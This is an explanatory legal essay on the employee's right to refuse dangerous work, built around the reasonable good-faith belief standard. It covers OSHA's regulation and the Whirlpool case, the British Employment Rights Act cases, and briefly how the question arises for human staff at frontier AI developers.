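# Reasonable Good-Faith Belief as the Legal Standard for Refusing Dangerous Work

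## What a right to refuse dangerous work is and what belief it requires

A right to refuse dangerous work protects a worker who declines an assigned task because of danger. If the employer dismisses, suspends or reprimands the worker for refusing, the worker can ask an arbitrator, a regulator or a court to reverse the decision. The United States, Britain and Canada all have some form of the right. Under most forms, the worker must have honestly believed there was a danger and had reasonable grounds for that belief, but need not have been correct.

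The right is an exception to an older and much broader duty to obey, and its conditions are hard to understand without that duty.

### Obey first, complain afterwards

An employee who thinks an order is improper must normally carry it out and dispute it later. In unionised workplaces people call this rule "work now, grieve later". A grievance is a formal complaint under the union contract, and an outside arbitrator usually makes the final decision on it. The New York Court of Appeals said in *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth* (1984) that a worker must obey even with substantial reason to believe that the order breaks the contract. NATCA's *Obey Now, Grieve Later Is Still the Law* (2016), a notice from the American air traffic controllers' union, describes a case at Lackland Air Force Base in which managers told an employee to follow a call-in procedure that conflicted with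 the union contract. He repeatedly followed the contract instead, the employer suspended him for five days, and the arbitrator upheld the suspension.

Defenders of the rule usually argue that work must continue during a dispute. Sentes (1977), in *Labour Arbitration and the Refusal to Perform Hazardous Work*, quotes an arbitrator in a Ford Motor case who wrote that "an industrial plant is not a debating society". The arbitrator reasoned that someone must direct production until the controversy is over, and that this authority belongs to the supervisors. CUPE 4094, a local of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, explains the rule differently to its members, saying that neither the union nor the employer can be the final judge of whether an order violates their agreement, so both must wait for the grievance procedure.

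This assumes that a later ruling can put matters right. An arbitrator can often do so, for example by awarding back pay for a lost shift or striking a reprimand from a file, but cannot compensate a worker who died because he obeyed. CUPE 4094 therefore tells members that the rule usually does not apply where the grievance process cannot provide an adequate remedy, and gives imminent danger as its example. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980) about the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main American workplace safety statute. The Court observed that the Act "does not wait for an employee to die or become injured", so it would be anomalous to read it as forbidding a worker with no other reasonable option to leave a place he reasonably believes is highly dangerous.

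Judges recognised a narrow exception to a servant's duty to obey long before safety statutes of this kind existed. In *Turner v Mason* (1845), an English case, a domestic servant asked for a night's leave because her mother was dangerously ill. Her master refused, she went anyway, and he dismissed her. The court sided with the master, but two of the judges said that a servant could refuse some orders. Baron Alderson thought that a servant might disobey where she "apprehends danger to her life", or had to leave a house to escape an infectious disease. Baron Rolfe went further and said that an order to stay in such danger is unlawful, so a servant who leaves has not disobeyed at all.

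The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British colonies, took up these remarks in *Bouzourou v Ottoman Bank* (1930), a judgment that Casemine reproduces. A bank clerk in Constantinople had refused a transfer to Mersina, in the Asiatic provinces of Turkey, because he knew no Turkish and the authorities there were unfavourable to him. He lost because the judges required an "immediately threatening danger by violence or disease" to the employee's own person, and he had not claimed that he would be in personal danger. An Armenian employee named Chakarian won against the same bank that year. XpertHR's *The Ottoman Bank v Chakarian* summarises the ruling as allowing an employee to refuse a transfer to an area where he would be at personal risk.

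These old cases leave unclear whether the servant must actually be in danger or only fear that she is. Alderson wrote of what the servant *apprehends*, while Rolfe wrote of a place where she *is* in danger. The difference matters in practice because a servant who flees a fever that turns out to be a cold has an excuse under Alderson's wording but perhaps not under Rolfe's.

### Refusal, stoppage and report

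A worker who sees a danger can respond in three ways. A *refusal* is declining to do one's own assigned task. A *stoppage* is halting work that other people are doing. A *report* is telling a manager, a regulator or some other body about the danger without stopping the work. One worker may do all three, but the legal consequences differ.

Legislators generally prefer that workers report dangers. Under the American statute, a worker can ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces it, to inspect a workplace. The agency must do so if the request gives reasonable grounds to believe that an imminent danger is present, and the employer may not punish the worker for asking. Fluegel (1979), in *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work*, noted that the agency's own manual ordinarily called for an inspection within 24 hours, which is too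 late for someone who must decide now whether to step onto a platform. Even after arriving, an inspector could not close the operation or order anyone out, and could only ask the employer to clear the area while the government sought an injunction from a federal court. Without some right to refuse, a worker would have had to face the danger or disobey an order in the meantime. Several of the judges whom Fluegel cites described this as a choice between one's job and one's life.

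A right to refuse protects the worker from *retaliation*, meaning dismissal, discipline or other harm inflicted because of the refusal, but it gives the worker no power over the employer. This limit was one of the main points in dispute in the American litigation. Congress had declined to let government inspectors shut down a plant on their own authority, and a federal appeals court concluded in 1977 that Congress could hardly have given ordinary employees a power it had withheld from experts. The court feared that a worker who abused such a power could cripple a business. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that refusing work is different from shutting down a plant. Employees who refuse may keep themselves out of danger, but they cannot order the employer to correct the hazard or "to clear the dangerous workplace of others".

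The Court's answer is legally sound, but it understates what a refusal can do. If the person refusing is the only one qualified to run a machine, the machine stops. Legally, though, a colleague who is willing to continue may do so, and the employer may still dispute the hazard. The power to stop work for everyone has to come from another source. Some laws give it to a *safety representative*, a worker chosen to represent colleagues on health and safety. Some companies give it to everyone on site, usually calling it *stop-work authority*.

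The refusal is also temporary and applies only to the task in question. AUPE's *Steward notes work now grieve later*, guidance from the Alberta Union of Provincial Employees, distinguishes a safety refusal from insubordination by the worker's willingness to do the job once it is safe. Management can assign safe tasks in the meantime. Some of the Canadian arbitrators whom Sentes studied even insisted that a refusing employee stay at the site and accept such work.

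### An honest belief with reasonable grounds

A worker has to decide whether to refuse before anyone has investigated, so the law needs a standard that a person can meet at that moment. Under the standard in general use, the worker must act in *good faith*, which means actually believing that the danger exists and refusing because of it. The belief must also be *reasonable*, meaning that a reasonable person in the worker's position, knowing what the worker knew, could hold it.

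A British example shows why neither half requires the danger to be real. In *Darren Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), the Court of Appeal considered a statute that protects employees who leave work "in circumstances of danger" which they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. Read literally, those words require a tribunal to decide first whether there was a danger, and only then whether the employee reasonably believed it was serious and imminent. Judge Tayler, who had heard the case at the stage below, tested the literal reading with a hypothetical. A green gas escapes at a workplace, and the employees reasonably take it for poison and leave. The employer dismisses them, and the gas turns out to be harmless. On the literal reading, the statute would not protect them, because there was never any danger.

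Tayler thought that result surprising. The statute plainly protects someone who reasonably overestimates how serious or how close a danger is, so it would be odd not to protect someone who makes an equally reasonable mistake about whether the danger exists. Lord Justice Underhill agreed in the Court of Appeal, saying that a reasonable belief that the danger exists is enough. His remark does not strictly bind later courts, because the claim failed for other reasons and the remark was not necessary to the decision. But the other two judges agreed with his judgment, and his reasoning is persuasive, because if protection depended on whether the gas was actually harmful, employees would have to stay and breathe it to find out whether they were allowed to leave.

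The employees in the green gas example keep their protection even though they were wrong, because their belief is honest and reasonable. Small changes to the facts would remove that protection.

Suppose the employer has shown the staff what the gas is, using a reading from a working monitor that nobody has reason to doubt. One worker is still terrified and walks out. The fear is honest but unreasonable, so the right to refuse does not protect the worker. Sincerity alone cannot be enough, because then no ventilation, measurement or explanation could answer a sufficiently anxious employee's refusal, and each person's duty to obey would depend on how easily they were frightened.

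Another worker sees the same unexplained green cloud, assumes that it is harmless, and leaves to watch a football match. A belief in danger would have been reasonable, but the worker did not hold it, and danger played no part in the decision, so the claim fails again. *Ferreri* came close to this. A New York highway employee refused a midnight snow-removal shift and afterwards invoked the health and safety exception. The New York Court of Appeals pointed out that he had not mentioned safety when he refused, and that he had offered to go on working past the end of his ordinary shift, which was hard to reconcile with a fear for his health. Without the requirement of honesty, workers could use any real defect in a workplace as an excuse for a refusal over pay or hours. An honest belief must also be the reason for the refusal. The Court of Appeal made this a separate question, which a tribunal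 must ask after considering whether the employee believed in the danger and whether the belief was reasonable.

The most uncomfortable case is a real danger that the worker does not believe in. Suppose the gas is lethal and the football supporter leaves for the match as before. Leaving protects the supporter from the gas, but the claim still fails on the Court of Appeal's questions, because the right protects a decision about danger and this worker made none. This can look perverse, since the employer can dismiss someone for walking out of a poisonous room. Responsibility for the leak is a separate matter. American employers, for example, have a general duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and they owe it whatever any worker believes.

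A worker who wrongly believes that a job is dangerous may still be protected from discipline, but can lose that protection by misjudging the strength of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this risk when it upheld the American rule, under which anyone who refuses work may be discharged or reprimanded if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. The Court thought this risk helped distinguish a right to refuse from the shutdown powers that Congress had rejected. The risk also gives workers a reason to hesitate, and some of those who hesitate will be right about the danger.

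### Serious, close and otherwise unavoidable

Besides the belief, most rules require that the harm be serious and close in time, and that the worker had no better way to avoid it. Each condition follows from the reason for having an exception. A later remedy can deal tolerably well with a minor injury, so the exception is for death and grave harm. If the danger is weeks away, there is time to call an inspector. A worker who could have avoided the danger by putting on a respirator or taking another task had no need to disobey.

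Sentes found an early version of this list in about fifty reported Canadian arbitration cases from 1954 to 1976. The worker had to believe honestly in the hazard, tell management about it in some detail when refusing, support the belief with objective data, and show that the task was *unusually* hazardous. Every job involves some risk, and Sentes complained that none of the cases explained how an arbitrator should tell normal risk from abnormal risk. Sentes, who worked for an asbestos workers' union, thought the criteria unnecessarily restrictive, particularly because the worker had to prove all of them.

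The other conditions for refusing work vary more than the requirement of an honest and reasonable belief, evidently because legislators have been willing to adapt them to different kinds of work. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, the general workplace rule requires a fear of death or serious injury and, usually, too little time for an inspection. Under the looser law for commercial drivers, a driver can refuse to take out an unsafe vehicle because of a danger to himself or the public. The driver must first have asked the employer to correct the defect, but OSHA lists no requirement that there be too little time for an inspection. In Britain the danger must be "serious and imminent" and one that the employee could not reasonably have averted.

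### Why the question arises at AI developers

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its employees prepare and supervise *training runs*, the long computations in which a model acquires its abilities. They carry out *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also work on the *release* of a model, when the company makes it available to customers or publishes it for anyone to download. An employee might come to believe that one of these tasks is dangerous, for example that a run should not start or that a release is going ahead based on an inadequate evaluation. The original reason for the exception may then apply with some force, since the company cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers have copied, and no later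 ruling could undo a catastrophe that followed. The usual conditions fit much less well, because the employee is seldom the person in danger, specialists may disagree about whether the danger exists, and any harm may come months after the task, through the acts of somebody the employee has never met.

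## Testing a refusal under OSHA's rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act contains no express right to refuse dangerous work. Section 11(c) forbids an employer to dismiss or otherwise punish an employee for exercising "any right afforded by" the Act, but the rights Congress wrote into it are mainly rights to complain, request an inspection and take part in proceedings. The right to refuse comes from a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), which the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, issued in 1973 to explain what section 11(c) covers.

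Under paragraph (b)(1) of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), employees have no general right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions. The Secretary of Labor expected employers to correct most hazards once they heard of them, and expected workers to request an inspection if their employers did not. An employer may therefore ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal duties on safety grounds. Paragraph (b)(2) makes an exception for an employee who must either leave a task undone or risk death or serious injury.

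Because the exception rested on the Secretary's reading of the Act, an employer could argue that the Secretary had misread it. Two federal appeals courts sided with employers on this point before the U.S. Supreme Court settled it in *Whirlpool*.

### The guard screen at Marion

Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described it in *Marshall v. Whirlpool Corporation* (1979), 13 miles of overhead conveyors carried parts around the building, and a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above a third of the floor to catch whatever fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen. They usually stood on its iron frames but sometimes had to step onto the mesh itself. Several had fallen partly through, and one had dropped to the floor and survived. The company began fitting heavier mesh in 1973, but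 on June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh.

The company then made some repairs, banned its staff from stepping on either the mesh or the frames, and told them to stand on raised mobile platforms and pull objects off with hooks. Two of the maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. On July 7 they told the maintenance superintendent, who let them go round with their foreman and point out the places that needed repair. Unsatisfied with the company's response, they asked the plant safety director on July 9 how to reach the local OSHA office. The director gave them the information but warned that they "had better stop and think". Deemer spoke to an OSHA official the same day.

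On July 10 the two men reported for the night shift at 10:45 p.m. Their foreman walked on some of the frames and then told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, an order that apparently violated the company's ban. When they refused, he sent them to the personnel office. The company made them clock out and lose six hours' pay, and later gave them written reprimands.

The Secretary of Labor sued on their behalf. The trial judge found that the men had genuinely feared death or serious harm, that the danger was real, and that they had no realistic alternative. He still ruled against them because he thought the regulation was invalid. The Sixth Circuit reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in February 1980.

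Whirlpool argued that Congress did not want workers walking off the job at all, because in 1970 it had dropped both the shutdown power for inspectors and a clause that critics called "strike with pay". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The dropped clause dealt with toxic substances and would have let workers stay away only after the employer had had 60 days to fix the problem, so it had no bearing on an immediate threat to life. Its opponents had mainly objected to paying people who were not working, which the regulation does not require employers to do. Justice Stewart, who wrote the opinion, added that inspectors cannot be everywhere at all times, and that the regulation gives employees the benefit of the employer's general duty even when no inspector is there.

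The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is perhaps more persuasive, because it does not depend on guessing why Congress dropped a clause. The judges compared two employees who face the same hazard. The first cannot reach an inspector by telephone, so he drives off to find one and brings him back. The employer may not dismiss him, because he is exercising the right to complain. The second telephones an inspector and stays clear of the hazard until the inspector arrives. Without the regulation, the employer could dismiss the second employee however grave the danger, and the judges thought this would trap anyone who did not know the law.

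The Supreme Court's judgment is narrow. The regulation gives refusing workers no power over the employer, and the Court expected workers to need it only rarely. The Court left open whether Whirlpool owed the men their six hours' pay. Whirlpool had not contested the finding that the men met the regulation's conditions, so the Court never examined how those conditions apply to particular facts. Most guidance on that comes from OSHA.

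### The five conditions

Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memorandum from the head of OSHA's whistleblower directorate to its regional offices, divided the regulation into five conditions:

1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. The worker refuses in good faith.
3. The worker has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the regulator.
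5. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

A worker must meet all five conditions, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*, the summary of the law that its investigators use. The desk aid also states that employees' right to follow OSHA's safety standards, for example by wearing required protective equipment, does not include a right to refuse work. A worker who can prove that the employer is breaking a standard must therefore still meet the five conditions.

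To show a reasonable fear, the worker needs facts that would lead a reasonable person in the same position to conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury. *Contractor Sued for Firing Worker Following Trench Hazard*, in the trade magazine Construction Equipment, describes an easy case. After a ladder broke, the employer wanted to lower a worker back into a deep, unprotected trench in a backhoe bucket. The worker objected that the trench might cave in again. The employer allegedly told him "to get in the hole or go home", and fired him when he refused. OSHA found the dismissal unlawful, and after inspecting the site it issued citations carrying $122,400 in penalties.

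Roger Wood was an electrician at a plant on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, that burned chemical weapons. In *Wood v. Chao* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit said conditions there were probably as dangerous as any in the world. In February 1991 Wood refused to work in a toxic area because his employer had not given him new corrective lenses for his protective mask, and the employer dismissed him. OSHA's regional office thought the dismissal was unlawful, but five years later the head of the agency decided that the refusal had not met the test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded in *Wood v. Herman* (2000) that Wood considered the change in his prescription significant, while his employer and the Labor Department considered it minor. Neither court ruled on who was right. The dispute suggests that a dangerous workplace is not enough to justify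 a refusal, and that the worker must be able to say how the particular defect could kill or maim.

Good faith fails if the worker's real reason was something other than the danger. Investigators have to infer motive from conduct, and *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), tells members to explain the hazard to the supervisor, offer to do other work and let management respond before doing anything else, preferably in front of a steward or colleagues. An older definition that still circulates, for instance in the Alaska Safety Alliance's *Refusing to Work because Conditions are Dangerous* (2024), describes good faith as having had reasonable grounds even if no imminent danger is found. That correctly reassures workers who turn out to be mistaken, but it fails to separate honesty from reasonableness.

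Garrahan told investigators to find out whether the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same task more safely. A worker can address this in advance by proposing a safer method, as two workers allegedly did in lawsuits that the Labor Department brought in 2024. *DOL Sues Pennsylvania Manufacturer Over Alleged Worker Retaliation* (Yaniz, 2024) describes a suit which alleges that Red Lion Controls told an employee to fetch stock using a ladder. The employee had trouble keeping three points of contact with it and suggested a forklift instead. The company allegedly answered that the job could "easily" be done on a ladder, and dismissed the employee, who had not backed down. *DOL Sues USPS Over Alleged Whistleblower Retaliation* (Yaniz, 2024) describes a trucking company's employee who allegedly refused to unload bulk mail at a Pennsylvania post office because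 the dock lift was malfunctioning, and asked for smaller hampers to move the mail safely. Postal staff allegedly turned down the request, accused the worker of refusing to handle mail, and confiscated the worker's badge. A worker who rejects a safe alternative offered by the employer will normally lose.

The time condition is the least clear, because OSHA and the courts have worded it in several ways. The regulation requires that there be too little time to *eliminate* the danger through regular enforcement channels. OSHA asks on its web page about refusals whether there was time for an *inspection*, and accepts a refusal where an inspection has already taken place. Garrahan, relying on *Whirlpool*, asked whether there was time to *tell* OSHA. The time needed for each can differ by years. After the death at Marion, OSHA ordered Whirlpool to correct the screen immediately and proposed a $600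 penalty. The commission that reviews such citations took nearly five years to uphold this one, then allowed the company six more months. A telephone call takes minutes, and Deemer had made his the day before he refused. The trial judge still found the refusal justified, and the Sixth Circuit treated the availability of an inspector at 11 at night as a question of fact. A call helps under every one of these readings, so a worker who has time to call should do so.

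Finally, the worker must have asked the employer to correct the danger, unless that was impossible. Deemer and Cornwell had asked twice in four days. A worker who leaves without saying anything will usually lose, and even one who speaks up can lose by leaving too soon. Auchter (1983), then the head of OSHA, wrote to a man who had warned his employer, the drug company Parke-Davis, about a water hazard and had then left for the rest of his shift to complain to OSHA. Auchter thought the law would probably have protected the man if he had stayed and been fired for refusing to expose himself to the hazard, but that it did not protect him because he left. This is hard to reconcile with the Sixth Circuit's example of the worker who drives off to find an inspector, although that worker came back. Staying at work is not one of the five conditions, but it is prudent. OSHA's public page, *Workers' Right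 to Refuse Dangerous Work*, advises workers to stay until the employer orders them to leave.

### How OSHA's own investigators went wrong

Garrahan wrote the 2016 memorandum because OSHA's staff were misapplying the test. In fiscal year 2014 they closed 165 complaints at the screening stage because they considered the refusal unprotected, which was 3.9 percent of the section 11(c) complaints closed at that stage. In fiscal 2015 they closed 138, or 3.3 percent. About 22 percent of the cases discussed by two internal review bodies in fiscal 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule, and Garrahan reported that no other substantive issue came up nearly as often. The reviewers saw only a selection of cases, and the misapplications were only possible ones, so this figure is not an error rate for refusals in general.

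The clearest mistake was that investigators had been dismissing complaints whenever the worker had not called OSHA, without checking whether there had been time to call. In one case, an employer assigned a general labourer to a forklift that he said he had never learned to drive, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. OSHA rejected his complaint because he had not contacted the agency, but nobody had checked whether he could have done so in ten minutes. In another, a man who worked with lead-contaminated waste arrived to find that his employer had replaced the type of protective suit he had trained with. He asked for an old one, the employer said no, and he refused to work and lost his job. OSHA dismissed his complaint for the same reason, though nothing indicated that he had had time to call before he refused. Garrahan instructed investigators to ask first whether the worker called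 and, if not, whether there was a period in which the worker reasonably could have.

Staff also tended to stop investigating once they found a defect in the refusal. A staffing agency sent a labourer to handle solid waste with protective equipment that he said was improper and had caused infections in both his hands. He reported this, and objected again when the agency sent him back to the same site. The agency fired him for insubordination, and OSHA dismissed his complaint. Garrahan agreed that his refusal was probably unprotected, but his reports were still protected, and investigators should have asked whether the agency fired him for making them. A worker who explains the danger before refusing has made a report, and section 11(c) covers that report even if the refusal itself is unprotected.

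Some of the errors came from haste. Staff recorded complaints as "invalid work refusals" and screened them out without noting the facts needed to decide, although learning whether a worker had an alternative or a chance to call generally takes a proper interview. Other staff confused whether a worker quit with whether the refusal was valid.

### Whether the danger must be imminent

According to a desk aid attached to Garrahan's memorandum, a worker's fear of death or serious injury must be objectively reasonable, and the risk "need not be 'imminent.'" But OSHA tells workers on its public page that good faith means they must "genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists". It used much the same phrase in *Refusing to Work Because Conditions are Dangerous*, a page that dates from 2012 or earlier.

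The regulation's wording supports Garrahan. Paragraph (b)(2) requires only a real danger and an urgent situation, and does not use the word "imminent". OSHA's whistleblower page also omits the word from its summary of section 11(c) but includes it in its summary of the railway workers' statute, which suggests that whoever drafted the page saw a difference. However, the U.S. Supreme Court used the word in *Whirlpool*, where it described a worker with reason to fear "an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury". The Court was describing when the right might arise, not defining a term, but an employer's lawyer will quote the phrase, and a judge is likely to give it more weight than a memorandum to OSHA's staff.

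The gap is smaller in practice than it looks, because the time condition also requires most of that urgency. If an inspector could deal with a hazard before it hurts anyone, the refusal fails whatever "imminent" means. The difference matters most where exposure is immediate but illness comes later, as with the man with the unfamiliar suit. Lead usually does its damage gradually, so he could hardly have said that he expected to die that day, but his exposure would have begun as soon as he started work. Garrahan held only that OSHA had rejected his refusal for a bad reason, not that the refusal was valid. If he had relied on the public page's wording, he might have concluded that he had no case and not complained.

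A worker deciding whether to refuse should plan for the stricter version and be able to explain why the harm, or at least the exposure, would start before OSHA could arrive. If a worker has already refused and the employer or investigator objects that the danger was not imminent, the worker should point to the regulation and to Garrahan's desk aid.

OSHA had not resolved the inconsistency by the summer of 2026. According to OSHA's *Policy Documents*, the agency has incorporated the 2016 memorandum into its April 2022 investigations manual and keeps the original active "for reference purposes only". In the manual, OSHA still refers investigators to the memorandum for the details of a refusal. A March 2026 directive, which Keith (2026) reproduced in *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* when Alaska adopted it, lets staff close complaints without interviewing anyone if the complaints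 fall outside OSHA's statutes, arrive too late or allege no retaliation. The directive does not cover unprotected refusals, so an investigator who suspects one still has to talk to the worker. The five conditions did not change in 2025 or 2026.

### One refusal, minute by minute

Garrahan gives few facts about the forklift case, so the details in this example are invented. Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. a supervisor tells a labourer to move pallets by forklift along a loading dock with an open edge and a four-foot drop. The labourer has never driven a forklift. At 9:02 he says so, points to the edge and asks for a trained driver. The supervisor replies that everyone is busy. At 9:04 the labourer offers to move the pallets with a hand truck, but the supervisor says that would take too long. At 9:06 the labourer says he will not drive the forklift until someone trains him, but will do any other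 job. He stays on the dock. At 9:10 the supervisor dismisses him.

His fear is reasonable because a forklift that goes over an edge can crush its driver, and he had no training in how to prevent that. He would have a weaker case if he had driven the same model for years in an earlier job. He named the danger before he refused and remained willing to work, which is good evidence of good faith. That evidence would be weaker if he had asked at 8:55 to leave early and the supervisor had said no. He had no reasonable alternative, because he proposed the hand truck and the supervisor rejected it. If the supervisor had suggested the hand truck and the labourer had turned it down, the refusal would fail.

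He did not call OSHA, but no inspector could have come in the ten minutes he spent trying to settle the matter with his supervisor, who wanted the pallets moved at once. He also asked for a correction at 9:02 and did not get one. He meets all five conditions, even if a forklift expert later testifies that the dock was wide enough for a beginner.

Suppose instead that the supervisor gives the order at 9:00 for a job at 2:00 p.m. The conversation is the same, but the labourer spends the morning on other work, calls nobody, and refuses at 2:00. He has had five hours, probably including a lunch break, to call OSHA, and his refusal will probably fail for that reason alone. If he had called at 9:30 and no inspector had come by 2:00, he would be in much the same position as Deemer. Even without the call, what he told the supervisor at 9:02 was a report, and he can still bring a complaint if the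 supervisor dismissed him for making it.

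## Testing a refusal in Britain, onshore, offshore and in construction

In Britain, the right to refuse is set out in an Act of Parliament, the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, so an employer cannot argue, as Whirlpool did, that an official went beyond the statute in creating it. Under section 100, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the employer's only or main reason was that the employee did one of several things to protect health and safety. Section 44 forbids penalties short of dismissal for the same conduct. The Act calls these penalties *detriments*, and they include stopping someone's pay.

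Automatic unfairness matters most to people who are new in a job, because section 100 has no minimum period of service. When the cases below arose, an employee needed one year's service, later two, to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, in which an employment tribunal asks whether the employer behaved reasonably.

Section 100(1)(c) covers an employee who reports something he reasonably believes is harmful or potentially harmful, if he could not practicably have raised it through a safety representative or committee. Section 100(1)(d) covers an employee who leaves the workplace or a dangerous part of it, proposes to leave, or refuses to return, because of danger "reasonably believed to be serious and imminent" that he could not reasonably have been expected to avert. Section 100(1)(e) covers an employee who has the same belief and takes "appropriate steps to protect himself or other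 persons from the danger".

None of these paragraphs mentions refusing a task, so an employee who stays on site and declines one job has to present the refusal either as keeping out of a dangerous part of the workplace under paragraph (d) or as an appropriate step under paragraph (e). The choice affects what he must prove, because a claim under (d) fails if he could reasonably have averted the danger, while (e) has no such condition. Under (e), the tribunal decides whether the step was appropriate, and must consider in particular what he knew and what facilities and advice he had. The employer also has a defence under (e) if the step was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed him for it.

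Parliament took this scheme from European law. Under Article 8(4) of Directive 89/391, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Rodgers*, employers may not disadvantage workers who leave their workstation "in the event of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". Article 8(5) requires employers to ensure that workers who cannot reach their superior can take appropriate steps themselves. The British wording is more generous in one respect, because a reasonable belief is enough under the Act, whereas Article 8(4) refers to the event of danger and does not mention belief. The directive allows governments to protect workers better than it requires.

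The directive applies to *workers*, but sections 44 and 100 originally applied only to *employees*, a narrower class in British law that leaves out many couriers and building labourers who do their work personally but have no contract of employment. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, a trade union, challenged this limit, and the High Court declared that restricting section 44 to employees breached the directive, as the law firm didlaw explains in *health and safety detriments*. The government responded with a 2021 amending order, which took effect on 31 May. The order extended the section 44 rights to leave and to take steps to workers, but kept the paragraph on reporting and all of section 100 for employees only. A worker who is not an employee therefore cannot claim unfair dismissal, although losing the contract would itself be a detriment.

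### The five questions in *Rodgers*

Darren Rodgers had been a laser cutter in Leeds for nine months when the first national Covid lockdown began in March 2020. His employer stayed open, as the government allowed, and followed the advice of an outside professional who had assessed the risk of infection. Rodgers worked until the Friday of that week and left without saying that he would not be back. On the Sunday he texted his manager that he would stay off work "until the lockdown has eased", because he had a seven-month-old baby and a child with sickle cell anaemia who would be extremely ill if he caught the virus. The manager replied "ok mate, look after yourselves", but the company dismissed Rodgers four weeks later.

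He claimed under section 100(1)(d) and lost at every level. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill divided the paragraph into five questions:

1. Did the employee believe that there was serious and imminent danger at the workplace?
2. Was that belief reasonable?
3. Could the employee reasonably have averted the danger?
4. Did the employee leave, propose to leave or refuse to return because of the danger?
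5. Was that the employer's only or main reason for the dismissal?

To win, the employee needs a "no" to the third question and a "yes" to the others.

Rodgers failed at the first stage. The employment judge accepted that he was very worried about Covid, but she found that he thought the danger was "all around" and did not think his workplace was seriously dangerous. He had worked all week without complaining. His text gave the lockdown as his reason for staying away, and he never offered to come back if the company improved its precautions. On the Monday, while under NHS advice to isolate, he drove a colleague with a broken leg to hospital.

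In case she was wrong about his belief, the judge also answered the next two questions, both against him. The workspace was about half the size of a football pitch and usually held no more than five people, and Rodgers accepted that keeping his distance was generally "not hard". He could have averted any remaining danger by keeping apart from the others, wearing a mask and washing his hands. If a particular task had brought him too close to someone, he could have refused that task or raised it with the company, so a good reason to refuse one task may not justify staying away from the workplace altogether.

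Rodgers's lawyers argued that the judge had wrongly required a danger that existed only at work. Underhill agreed that this would have been a mistake. An employee who reasonably believes there is serious and imminent danger at work may leave, even if he would meet the same danger "on the bus or in the supermarket". The danger must be present at the workplace, so fear of the journey alone is not enough under paragraph (d). But Underhill read the judge's decision as a finding about what Rodgers actually thought of his workplace, and the lawyers had not challenged that finding.

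This is a fine distinction, and Underhill admitted that it left a puzzle, because the judge never explained why a man who felt safe at work had stopped going there. The drive to hospital is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both men wore masks, the passenger sat in the back, and people who fear an infection will still take risks for an injured friend. The better evidence against Rodgers was that he had worked for a week without showing any fear of the workplace.

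The tribunal made no finding on why the company dismissed him. The employment judge implied that he might have had a good claim for ordinary unfair dismissal if he had worked there long enough to bring one, and Underhill said her remark did not surprise him.

### Appeal rulings since 2022

Marie-Pierre Herve worked as a personal assistant in an office at the London home of her employer, Abraham Goldstein. Her partner was at high risk from Covid, and Goldstein and his wife often went without masks near her. She could do about 85 percent of her work from her own home. In November 2020, with a second lockdown about to begin, she told Goldstein that she would work from home while it lasted. He pressed her to keep coming in, and she resigned. An employment tribunal held that Goldstein's response had broken her contract, so her resignation counted as a dismissal, and that the dismissal was automatically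 unfair.

In *Abraham Goldstein v Marie-Pierre Herve* (2024), Goldstein relied on *Rodgers*, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, dismissed his appeal. Unlike Rodgers, Herve had concerns about her particular workplace, and the first tribunal had believed her. It had also accepted that other people would not have seen a serious and imminent danger in the same conditions, but thought that reasonable people could differ and that hers was a reasonable view. Mrs Justice Eady, who heard the appeal, added that the danger must be imminent but the resulting harm may not have to be, and gave asbestos particles as an example.

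Darrell Miles, a driving examiner in Pontefract, lost on facts closer to Herve's than to Rodgers's. His doctor had told him that he had severe kidney disease, though it was mild. In July 2020 he refused to go back to testing learners because he could not keep two metres away from anyone in a car. His employer stopped his pay and he resigned. The tribunal found that he reasonably believed the work was harmful or potentially harmful, but that he could not reasonably believe it was seriously and imminently dangerous. The agency had cut daily tests from seven to five, required masks and cleaning, and taken advice from public health officials, while Miles had decided to accept nothing less than two metres' distance.

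The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld both findings in *Darrell Miles v Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency* (2023). It accepted that employees should not have to make burdensome enquiries, but thought Miles's failure to seek occupational health advice was only one of several factors against him. The case shows that a belief strong enough to justify a report may not justify staying away from work. Miles could not rely on his report either, because he could have gone first to the safety representative who covered his test centre.

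Judges have not settled whether one refusal can fall under both paragraph (d) and paragraph (e). Judge Tayler thought in *Rodgers* that it could not, a view he recalled in *Miles*. But in *Goldstein* the first tribunal applied both paragraphs to the same refusal, and Eady found no error. Until a higher court decides, an employee would be wise to claim under both.

### When the employer disagrees about the danger

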